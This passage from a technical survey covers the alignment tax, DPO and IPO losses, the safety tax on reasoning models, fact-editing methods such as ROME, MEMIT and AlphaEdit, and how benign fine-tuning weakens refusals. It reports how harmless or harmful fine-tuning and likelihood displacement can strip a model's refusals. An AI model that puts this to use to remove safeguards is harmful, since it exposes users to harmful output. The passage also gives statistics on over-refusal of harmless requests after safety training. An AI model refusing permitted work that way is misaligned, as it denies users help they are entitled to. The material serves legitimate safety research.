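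Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty in place of the pretraining term. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, they raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, and measured the penalty against the original GPT-3. The reward fell sharply, yet the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered. With the pretraining term, any γ of 20 or more restored both. Customers' prompts contain little French translation, so this fits the later finding that a penalty mostly preserves behaviour on the text it covers.

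The pretraining text also pulled some models back toward behaviour that the alignment training was meant to change, because replay preserves old behaviour whether or not it is wanted. On TruthfulQA, the smallest GPT-3 answered truthfully 31% of the time. RL alone raised this to 55%, but RL with pretraining text left it at 30%. The largest model kept most of its improvement, going from 28% to 76% with RL alone and to 71% with the mix.

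### Averaging the weights before and after

Replay also doubled InstructGPT's training time. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, looked for remedies that required less training, using OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They first taught it to follow instructions, then repeatedly had it write several answers to each prompt and trained it on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

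The simplest remedy worked best. If θ₀ denotes the weights before the preference training and θ₁ the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Varying α from 0 to 1 traces a trade-off curve from one training run. Lin, Lin and colleagues compared it with the curves for early stopping, LoRA, penalties on weight changes and penalties on output changes. Every method reduced the tax but also lowered the reward somewhat, and averaging had a better curve than nearly all the others. Averaging also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was four times as large as the preference data. They suggest this was still too little text, since it covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

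A rough calculation shows why moving the weights partway back can reduce the damage to old tasks while keeping much of the reward. If the reward grows in proportion to the distance the weights move, and the loss on old tasks grows with the square of that distance, then a model halfway along has half the reward but only a quarter of the damage. This would favour early stopping and weight penalties too, so it can't explain why averaging did better. Lin, Lin and colleagues propose that the averaged model combines useful features from both versions, mainly in the early layers, where different tasks need similar features. When they averaged only those layers, both the reward and the old abilities improved. Their refined method, which gives each group of layers its own α, improved the curve further, including on Mistral-7B, a larger model.

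Averaging has looked like a worse tradeoff after SFT. In Sanyal and colleagues' mathematics experiments, it prevented most of the forgetting but lost about a quarter of the gain.

### How hard do preference losses push?

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of answers, usually with DPO. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, let the margin h be

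$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

where "ref" marks the frozen model from which training started. The margin measures how far training has shifted the odds toward the preferred answer. DPO and a rival, identity preference optimization (IPO), minimise

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

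Both losses derive from objectives with a KL penalty, whose strength is β in one case and τ in the other. The difference shows up when nearly everyone agrees on which answer is better. If a share p of labellers prefers the first answer, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives a best margin of log(p/(1 − p))/β for DPO and (2p − 1)/(2τ) for IPO. With β and τ both at 0.1:

| Share preferring the first answer | Best margin under DPO | Best margin under IPO |
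|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

When the preference is unanimous, DPO's optimal margin is infinite for any β, so a larger β doesn't help. DPO's push weakens as the margin grows, to 76% of its initial strength at a margin of 5 and 24% at a margin of 20, but never reaches zero. IPO's push reaches zero at a margin of 5 and reverses beyond it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes the difference to DPO's implicit reward, which has no upper bound and so can overwhelm the KL penalty, whereas IPO's preferences are bounded.

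Ordinary datasets can make preferences look unanimous when they aren't. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, which is what one would expect if each had an 84% chance of choosing the more popular answer. But most comparisons had only one label, to save money, and a loss computed from one label per pair treats every preference as certain. This matters less with a separate reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts that Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO in 2023, argued that learning a reward function first is itself a source of regularisation, which DPO removes.

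A finite target can keep a model from learning the correct ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can reach an IPO loss of zero and still rank a pair incorrectly. If the original model favours the rejected answer by 8 units of log-probability and the target margin is 5, training shifts the gap by 5 and leaves the rejected answer ahead by 3, which makes it about 20 times as likely as the preferred one.

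A finite target margin also does not keep the model close to where it started. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose the original model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, and the target margin is 5. If training lowers these probabilities to 0.002 and 0.0000067, the margin is about 5 and the IPO loss is almost zero. The preferred answer has still lost nine-tenths of its probability, and the loss does not depend on which other answers gained it.

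### When the probability goes to a third answer

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al., 2024) calls this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and found that the probability can go to an answer with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" much more likely.

An invented example with two features shows how. A model computes each token's logit as the inner product of the token's vector with its internal representation of the prompt. Say the first feature stands for refusal and the second for something incidental. DPO moves the representation toward "No" and away from "Never", along the difference of their vectors, which is (0, 0.8):

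| Token | Vector | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Never | (1, −0.6) | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.55 |

"No" and "Never" are both refusals, so refusal cancels out of the difference and only the incidental feature remains. "Yes" has the most of that feature. With a step of size 2, the logit of "Yes" rises by 1.6, while that of "No" rises by 0.32 and that of "Never" falls by 0.96. The margin between "No" and "Never" is then only 1.28, so an IPO target of 5 would not have prevented the reversal. A gentler loss limits the size of the update but doesn't change its direction.

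Razin and colleagues saw the same thing when they used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more reliably. Its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In many of the training pairs, both answers were refusals, and training moved probability from refusals to harmful answers. To prevent this, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers in each pair were, and removed the most similar pairs before training. This preserved refusals better than adding an SFT term on the preferred answers did.

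### The safety tax on reasoning models

Since 2025, most measurements of the tax have concerned reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Training a model to reason tends to make it less safe, so developers train it on safety afterwards. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured both steps on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from an instruction-tuned Qwen model. They used SFT on 1,000 safety examples, either short, fixed refusals (DirectRefusal) or refusals with long reasoning that another model had written (SafeChain):

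| Model | Average of three reasoning tests | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then SFT on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Then SFT on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model much safer but left it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain had smaller effects on both safety and reasoning. On another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the score on graduate-level science questions by 8 points without making the model any safer. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause.

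Later results contradict that. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared several datasets and objectives on two reasoning models. Their RL method uses a reward model and a KL penalty. CPO is a preference loss similar in spirit to DPO. Each cell gives the average of four reasoning tests, which follows from the published scores, and then the refusal rate on AIR-Bench, a set of risky requests:

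| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 / 26% | 67.7 / 40% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 50.6 / 41% | 59.9 / 43% |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 52.0 / 41% | 64.9 / 55% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 52.7 / 25% | 64.7 / 29% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 54.5 / 59% | 68.1 / 51% |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 55.9 / 66% | 68.5 / 58% |

Jia and colleagues' results suggest that the training data affects reasoning more than the choice between RL and SFT does, although they conclude that RL preserves reasoning and SFT often damages it. On the STAR-1 prompts, RL ended 1.4 and 0.4 points ahead of SFT in reasoning on the two models, and neither method lowered the average. Changing the SFT dataset moved the Qwen3 average by as much as 8 points. The objective mattered more on the worse dataset, where CPO reduced reasoning less than SFT did on both models and made them at least as safe.

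STAR-1 did reduce reasoning performance in another study, where SFT on it lowered the reasoning average of s1.1-7B from 57.8 to 40.7. That study used a learning rate of 0.00005, ten times the rate that Jia and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues used the same high rate, as did Joshi and colleagues in their aggressive run on tool use. The models and tests differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but part of the reported safety tax probably comes from large update steps.

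### Refusals in the model's own words

That study, by Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, held the settings fixed and changed the data. Before training, the model rewrote each example's reasoning and refusal in its own words. If a rewrite ran on too long or commented on the instructions, they kept the original. Then they ran ordinary SFT:

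| Model and dataset | Reasoning: before | Original data | Rewritten data | Safety: before | Original data | Rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 38.3 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 38.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 38.3 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 27.6 | 97.0 | 93.9 |

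Rewriting the training data recovered up to 30 points of reasoning performance with the same loss function and almost the same level of safety. This agrees with evidence that training on text close to a model's own output causes less forgetting. But reasoning still fell by 8 to 15 points, and the 32-billion-parameter model became easier to jailbreak than when it was trained on the original data.

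In one test, gentler training settings removed the remaining loss in reasoning. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on rewritten DirectRefusal examples, using a memory-saving form of LoRA and a fifth of the learning rate. Safety reached 98.7 and the reasoning average rose slightly, to 59.2. The comparison run on the original data scored the same as the untrained model on all three safety tests, so it had apparently learned no refusals. Rewriting the data may therefore matter most when fitting power is low, because it leaves the model less to learn.

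A model may need very little training to learn to refuse. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised the safety score from 38.3 to 89.3. But the model also began to refuse harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, a change that reasoning tests don't measure. It answered all of these questions before training but only about half afterwards, whether it had seen ten examples or a thousand.

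### The newest measurements

In November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reported a method that acts on the inner product between gradients. Each RL step combines a safety gradient s with a gradient r from mathematics, programming and general questions. If s · r is negative, the two conflict, and the method replaces s with

$$s - \frac{s \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r$$

For s = (3, −5) and r = (1, 1), the inner product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (4, −4), which is orthogonal to r. The guarantee holds only for small steps and the kinds of reasoning that r represents.

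SAVeR² raised the safety average of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 44.0 to 92.8, while the model's average on five general tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. Plain GRPO and PPO lowered the general average to 61.8 and 62.1 and left the model less safe than SAVeR² did. Jia and colleagues' RL run had not reduced the same model's general capabilities, so on-policy training alone does not determine whether they fall. SAVeR² still lowered the 7B model's programming score on LiveCodeBench from 39.8 to 33.7. On DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, MMLU fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

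The reasoning examples seem to have mattered at least as much as the projection. Removing the examples lowered the programming score by a further 3.6 points, compared with 1.2 for removing the projection. Removing either one lowered the mathematics score by about 2.5 points.

The largest remaining drawback was again that the model refused harmless requests. The original model refused 5% of them, and the model given safety training without harmless examples refused 48%. Adding harmless examples to the training and rewarding the model for answering them reduced refusals to 22%, but also lowered the average score on two safety tests from 99.0 to 96.1.

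## What else changes when a single fact is edited?

Editing a single fact mostly changes the model's answers about similar facts. An edit that moves a Turkish university from Ankara to Glasgow may make the model place other Ankara institutions in Glasgow too. After thousands of edits, a model can also lose general abilities, such as writing coherent text. Fact editing is the clearest test of locality because one answer should change while nearly all others stay the same.

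### Scoring an edit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. The statements are false so that the new answer starts out unlikely. One of them moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model, given "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", assigns Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara. Generalisation applies the same test to rewordings, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". Specificity uses prompts about neighbours, in this case other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, and measures how often Ankara remains more likely than Glasgow. A model can pass all three tests without ever writing the right answer, because they only compare the probabilities of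 the two cities.

How local an edit appears depends heavily on which other facts are tested. An older benchmark, zsRE, checks one randomly chosen unrelated fact per edit. When Meng, Bau and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on single facts, accuracy on these random facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%, so the edits looked almost perfectly local. On CounterFact's neighbours, specificity fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

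### Norm limits and learned edits

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, worked with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They first trained it on a set of about 34,000 facts, then changed some of those facts. Ideally, they would have minimised the loss on the new facts while capping any rise in the loss on all the others. That was too expensive, so they capped the movement of each weight instead:

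$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x} L(x;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\theta_i - \theta_{0,i}| \le \delta$$

Here m is the number of training examples and θ₀ the starting weights. Unlike a weight penalty, which lets a weight move further if the gain is large enough, this is a hard limit. A tiny δ prevents learning, and a very large one amounts to plain fine-tuning. These are the accuracies, in percent, when only the last layer could change:

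| Training | Changed facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | | 50.5 |
| 32 facts, no limit | 82.5 | 1.1 |
| 32 facts, with limit | 77.8 | 43.4 |
| 32 facts, with limit and replay of old facts | 74.3 | 46.5 |
| 512 facts, with limit | 69.9 | 14.7 |
| 512 facts, with limit and replay of old facts | 70.6 | 15.3 |

The limit prevented most of the damage from 32 edits but not from 512. Replay added little, perhaps because half of every batch still consisted of the few edited facts.

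Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, trained small networks to make the edits. Their method, MEND, takes the gradient that fine-tuning would use for one fact and converts it into a more targeted weight change. The editing networks learn from many practice edits by minimising

$$L = -c \log p_{\tilde\theta}(y' \mid x') + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

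where θ̃ denotes the edited weights, x′ a rewording of the edited prompt, y′ its new answer and x with the subscript "loc" a random unrelated input. The constant c is 0.1. The loss thus trains directly for generalisation and output locality.

Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with plain fine-tuning on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Plain fine-tuning succeeded on 80% of edits and raised perplexity on unrelated text by 0.125, while MEND succeeded on 88% and raised it by only 0.031. Adding a KL term, which penalizes changes on unrelated text, to plain fine-tuning reduced its success rate to 36% and the perplexity rise only to 0.109. On the smaller GPT-Neo, the KL term reduced the perplexity rise much more, from 0.195 to 0.026, but success fell from 55% to 40%. Training was capped at 100 steps, which may explain part of the lost success, since the KL term doesn't lower the target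 probability of the new answer.

MEND is trained to preserve a model's outputs on random unrelated inputs, which does little to protect closely related facts. After MEND edited one model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, the model also named him as vice president. Meng, Bau and colleagues found a specificity of only 37.9% for MEND on GPT-2 XL, and 5.5% for a version trained on CounterFact edits.

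### Choosing the direction of the change

Meng, Bau and colleagues proposed to pick the direction of the weight change from what the model already stores. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, and they treat one of its weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. Its input is a key k that identifies the subject, and its output Wk is a value that holds what the model recalls about the subject. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. A KL penalty on prompts such as "Gazi University is a" keeps the model from forgetting what kind of thing the subject is. ROME then stores the new pair by solving

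$$\min_{\hat W} \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

where K and V hold the existing keys and values. The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}, \qquad C = K K^{\top}$$

Nobody can list a model's stored keys, so Meng, Bau and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended this to thousands of facts at once and spread the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference between the two objectives. ROME must fit the new fact exactly, whereas the newer method, MEMIT, only adds the squared error on the new facts to the squared error on the old ones. Its update is

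$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - W K_1$$

where K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and C₀ is a weighted estimate of C. A larger weight protects old facts more and fits new ones less.

In AlphaEdit, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) removed the error on old facts from the objective and restricted the update instead. They compute a projection P onto the directions that stored keys do not use, so that PK₀ = 0 for the matrix K₀ of stored keys, and minimise

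$$\lVert (W + \Delta P) K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2$$

where K with the subscript p holds the keys of earlier edits. Since (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, the stored facts should stay exactly as they were.

An invented case with two-component keys shows how the methods differ. Say the stored keys are mostly large in the first component, so that C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and the edit concerns the key (1, 1). AlphaEdit here counts the second direction as unused. Each cell gives the share of the intended change in output that reaches a key:

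| Update | Edited key (1, 1) | Key (1, 0) | Key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, scaled to fit exactly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ROME | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| MEMIT | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

ROME moves the side effects away from the direction that most stored facts use and onto the rarer one, so a neighbour that shares the edited subject's unusual features can change more than it would under plain fine-tuning. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the projection also removes part of the update, so an edit can fail when its key overlaps heavily with the protected directions.

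All these methods have published CounterFact scores on GPT-J. The single-edit results below come from Meng, Bau and colleagues, those for 2,000 edits in batches of 100 from Fang and colleagues, and those for 10,000 from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues. Each cell gives efficacy, then specificity, in percent:

| Method | 1 edit | 2,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16.3 / 83.0 | 16.2 / 83.1 | 15.2 / 83.5 |
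| Plain fine-tuning (weight decay at 10,000) | 100 / 10.3 | 92.2 / 43.4 | 99.4 / 46.9 |
| Norm-constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 / 78.6 | | |
| MEND | 97.4 / 53.9 | 46.2 / 53.9 | 15.7 / 83.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 / 78.9 | 57.5 / 52.1 | 50.2 / 50.2 |
| MEMIT | | 98.6 / 63.6 | 98.9 / 73.7 |
| AlphaEdit | | 99.8 / 75.5 | |

For a single edit, norm-constrained fine-tuning looks as good as ROME except in generalisation, where it scored 47.9% against ROME's 99.1%, so it had mostly learned one sentence. ROME fits the new fact exactly but disturbs few neighbouring facts, so a strong fit need not cause much damage if the change goes in a suitable direction. Softening the fit still has some effect, since MEMIT had slightly better specificity but worse generalisation than ROME when there were only a few edits.

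MEND's specificity score and both of ROME's scores at 10,000 edits are misleading. MEND kept its specificity by leaving the model almost unchanged, and ROME's 50% on both measures matches random choice between the two answers.

### Thousands of edits

A single edit usually has minor side effects, though occasionally one ROME edit can destabilise a whole model. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied edits to GPT-J one after another. Specificity fell steadily with both ROME and MEMIT, and the model lost earlier edits, about three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains that small unintended changes add up and that later edits can overwrite earlier ones.

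The damage also extends to abilities unrelated to the edited facts. After 10,000 edits by fine-tuning, GPT-J still had an efficacy of 99.4%, but its score for text variety had fallen from 622 to 294, and it could no longer write properly. Gu and colleagues found in 2024 that editing harms general abilities and proposed a regularised editor, RECT. In Fang and colleagues' test on GPT-J, RECT matched MEMIT's efficacy and raised specificity from 63.6% to 72.2%, but lowered generalisation from 95.5% to 86.6%.

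On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's scores on six general language tests held up through 3,000 edits, while those of the other methods had fallen close to zero by 2,000. But its specificity fell from 89.5% to 67.9% after 2,000 edits. This was possible because AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled keys and is approximate even for those. Real keys have at least a small component in every direction, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured the resulting changes to stored knowledge and found that they grew with the number of edits and were often larger than MEMIT's.

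*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tested AlphaEdit and MEMIT on a sequence of 10,000 edits. Both methods failed after 2,000, with the edited models losing edit success and general language ability. Applying all 10,000 edits as one batch still worked, so much of the damage seems to come from making the edits in sequence.

Newer methods have better reported locality. *ALOE* (2026) tested editors on three model families with up to 1,301 edits, checking whether answers to unrelated prompts stayed exactly the same. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored between 0.33 and 0.58 on this measure, where 1 means no change. The ALOE method, which stores edits as small low-rank operators and looks them up by meaning, scored at least 0.98 on every model and benchmark, and at least 95.5% of its edits succeeded.

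### Edits that are too local

An edit can also change too little. If an edit moves Gazi University to Glasgow, a model that still places it in Turkey has learned the new statement without its implications. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore extends generalisation to every answer that logically depends on the edited fact. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes two benchmarks, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, that test whether an edit changes these dependent answers, including those that take several steps of reasoning.

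Meng, Bau and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. After a ROME edit, the model wrote that the tower stands across from St. Peter's Basilica. After norm-constrained fine-tuning of the attention weights, it gave the new location when the prompt matched the training sentence, but otherwise still described the tower as a symbol of France. ROME and MEMIT edits, however, work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about who Tim Cook is does not change its answer about who runs Apple.

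Ripple effects complicate any objective that rewards staying close to the base model. If an edit moves Gazi University to Glasgow, the university's country should change too, but a KL penalty on old text about the university would push the model back toward Turkey. To avoid this, developers would have to work out every consequence of the edit and remove it from the text the penalty covers. This is harder with CounterFact's false statements, because it isn't clear what follows from them, such as whether a Gazi University in Glasgow would teach in English.

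### Did researchers test fine-tuning fairly?

For years, researchers in this field used fine-tuning mainly as a weak baseline. In the single-edit comparison, Meng, Bau and colleagues pushed the model strongly toward the new answer. They trained one layer at a learning rate of 0.0005 until the loss fell to 0.03, a probability of about 97% for that answer. They searched for the best layer but not for a better learning rate. Their rate was 50 times the one used in OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning, although training a single layer may need a higher rate than training all of them.

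Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, criticise how later work usually measures edit success. The usual test uses teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer at each step, and ignores anything the model would write past the length of the correct answer. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right 90% of the time when the earlier ones are correct. The model would score 90% under teacher forcing but write the whole answer correctly only 59% of the time.

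They retested six editors with free generation and a judge model. The results below are success rates on Llama 3 8B for single edits, in percent. QAEdit is their benchmark of ordinary questions, and they used only those that the model had answered wrongly before editing:

| Method | zsRE, usual test | zsRE, free generation | QAEdit, usual test | QAEdit, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 70.6 | 100 | 56.0 |
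| ROME | 99.6 | 82.0 | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 98.2 | 80.3 | 96.7 | 64.9 |
| WISE | 85.9 | 9.1 | 91.0 | 12.1 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 3.6 | 99.9 | 1.8 |

The usual test overstated the success of every method, so test design does not explain why fine-tuning looked weak. When the models generated text freely, fine-tuning did worse than ROME on Llama 3 but slightly better on Llama 2 (61.1% against 58.5% on QAEdit). WISE and GRACE did worst, even though they leave the original weights unchanged and store edits in added modules, mainly because the models went on to write errors after the correct answer. After 1,000 edits in sequence, the average success rate across methods was only about 10%.

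The training procedure explains more of how well fine-tuning performs. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reported that fine-tuning beat ROME and MEND at 10,000 zsRE edits, probably because it trained on all the edits together. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) later found that small changes, such as computing the loss only on the new answer, let fine-tuning match or beat specialised editors when making many edits at once.

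Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, then isolated the order of training. Most editing studies had trained on one fact until the model memorised it and then moved to the next, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes several passes over the whole set. They compared the two on 1,000 zsRE facts, still updating on one example at a time:

| Model | Edit success, fact by fact | Edit success, several passes | General ability, fact by fact | General ability, several passes |
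|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 99.7 | 28.3 | 39.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1 | 100 | 18.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.7 | 99.8 | 25.4 | 34.3 |

When Llama learned one fact at a time, it retained 96% of the last fifth of the edits but only 51% of the first fifth. Making several passes over the edits fixed this forgetting, but Llama's general ability score was still only 39.3, compared with about 57 for a variant that learned almost none of the edits. Larger batches recovered much of this loss but slightly reduced generalisation.

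Yang, Tang and colleagues also tried training Llama in 160 different places. Nearly all gave almost perfect edit success, but edits to early layers generalised best and edits to later layers did the least harm to general ability. With several passes, larger batches and a well-chosen layer, fine-tuning made 100,000 edits without reducing the model's general ability, and it worked on models with up to 72 billion weights.

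This method needs all the earlier edits, because developers add each new edit to the list and train on the whole list again, which amounts to replay. Specialised editors also hold up much better when they can process all the edits together, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning is better for making a single edit to an already edited model.

In their main experiments, Yang, Tang and colleagues also measured general ability rather than specificity on neighbours, the measure on which plain fine-tuning had done worst. *KLOD* (2026) tested locality and found that fine-tuning could make edits successfully while locality collapsed. Its objective is designed to preserve the model's probabilities for tokens other than the new answer. After 3,000 CounterFact edits on Llama 3 8B, 99.7% of the edits worked and the locality score was 44.75, compared with less than 2 for two competing methods.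 The method gained this locality by sacrificing some generalisation, and on Qwen2.5 7B its locality score was only 29.45.

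## Do gentler objectives keep a model's refusals intact?

Gentler objectives can keep refusals intact when the new training data are harmless. A loss that limits change in the first few tokens of each answer has kept refusals almost intact while models learned nearly as much as with ordinary SFT. Limiting change across the whole model is less dependable. With LoRA, for example, a model kept its refusals in a short run but lost many of them in a longer one.

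### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models for one pass on ordinary public datasets. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The harmful-response rates below count only answers with a score of 5. Each cell gives the rate before and after training:

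| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | | 0% → 18.8% |

The Llama runs used Meta's recommended settings. On Alpaca, a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further, but extra passes through the data did not always. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data removes refusals far faster, and if that data is narrow, it can also make a model misbehave more broadly.

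Some harmless datasets weaken refusals much more than others. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The harmful-response rate rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them, nearly all trained on general or coding instructions. Under LoRA fine-tuning, the general-instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly each raised the rate by a median of 22 points, and a set of coding instructions raised it by 15. School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusals, although mathematics raised the rate by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo 2 13B. Another exception is Joshi and colleagues' bar-exam training, which lowered refusals by 12 points.

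The harmful-response rate also varies by chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, the rate typically changed by about 5 points and once by 26. A method that looks a few points safer in a single run may therefore be no safer.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Zeng and colleagues offered two possible explanations: the model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might conflict with refusing. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the weakness to the first few tokens of an answer.

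Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues tested the effect of such openings by starting the answers of Llama-2-7B without safety training with a refusal phrase. Its harmful-response rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The researchers also measured the KL divergence between the two versions at each token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mainly changed how an answer starts.

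This results from the usual training methods. People who write example refusals rarely begin by complying and then refuse, so SFT data contains few such cases. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on harmful examples, the loss and the gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's probabilities changed most there. They argue that early tokens also matter in harmless fine-tuning. Their remedy is a loss with a separate limit for each position t:

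$$L = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function from the two-weight classifier, "aligned" marks the frozen model from before the fine-tuning, and β sets how tight the limit is. The gradient for each token is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

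At the start the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the weight is 1, as in plain SFT. If a token has become r times as likely, the weight works out at 2/(1 + r^β):

| The token has become | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as likely | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| e² (7.4) times as likely | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
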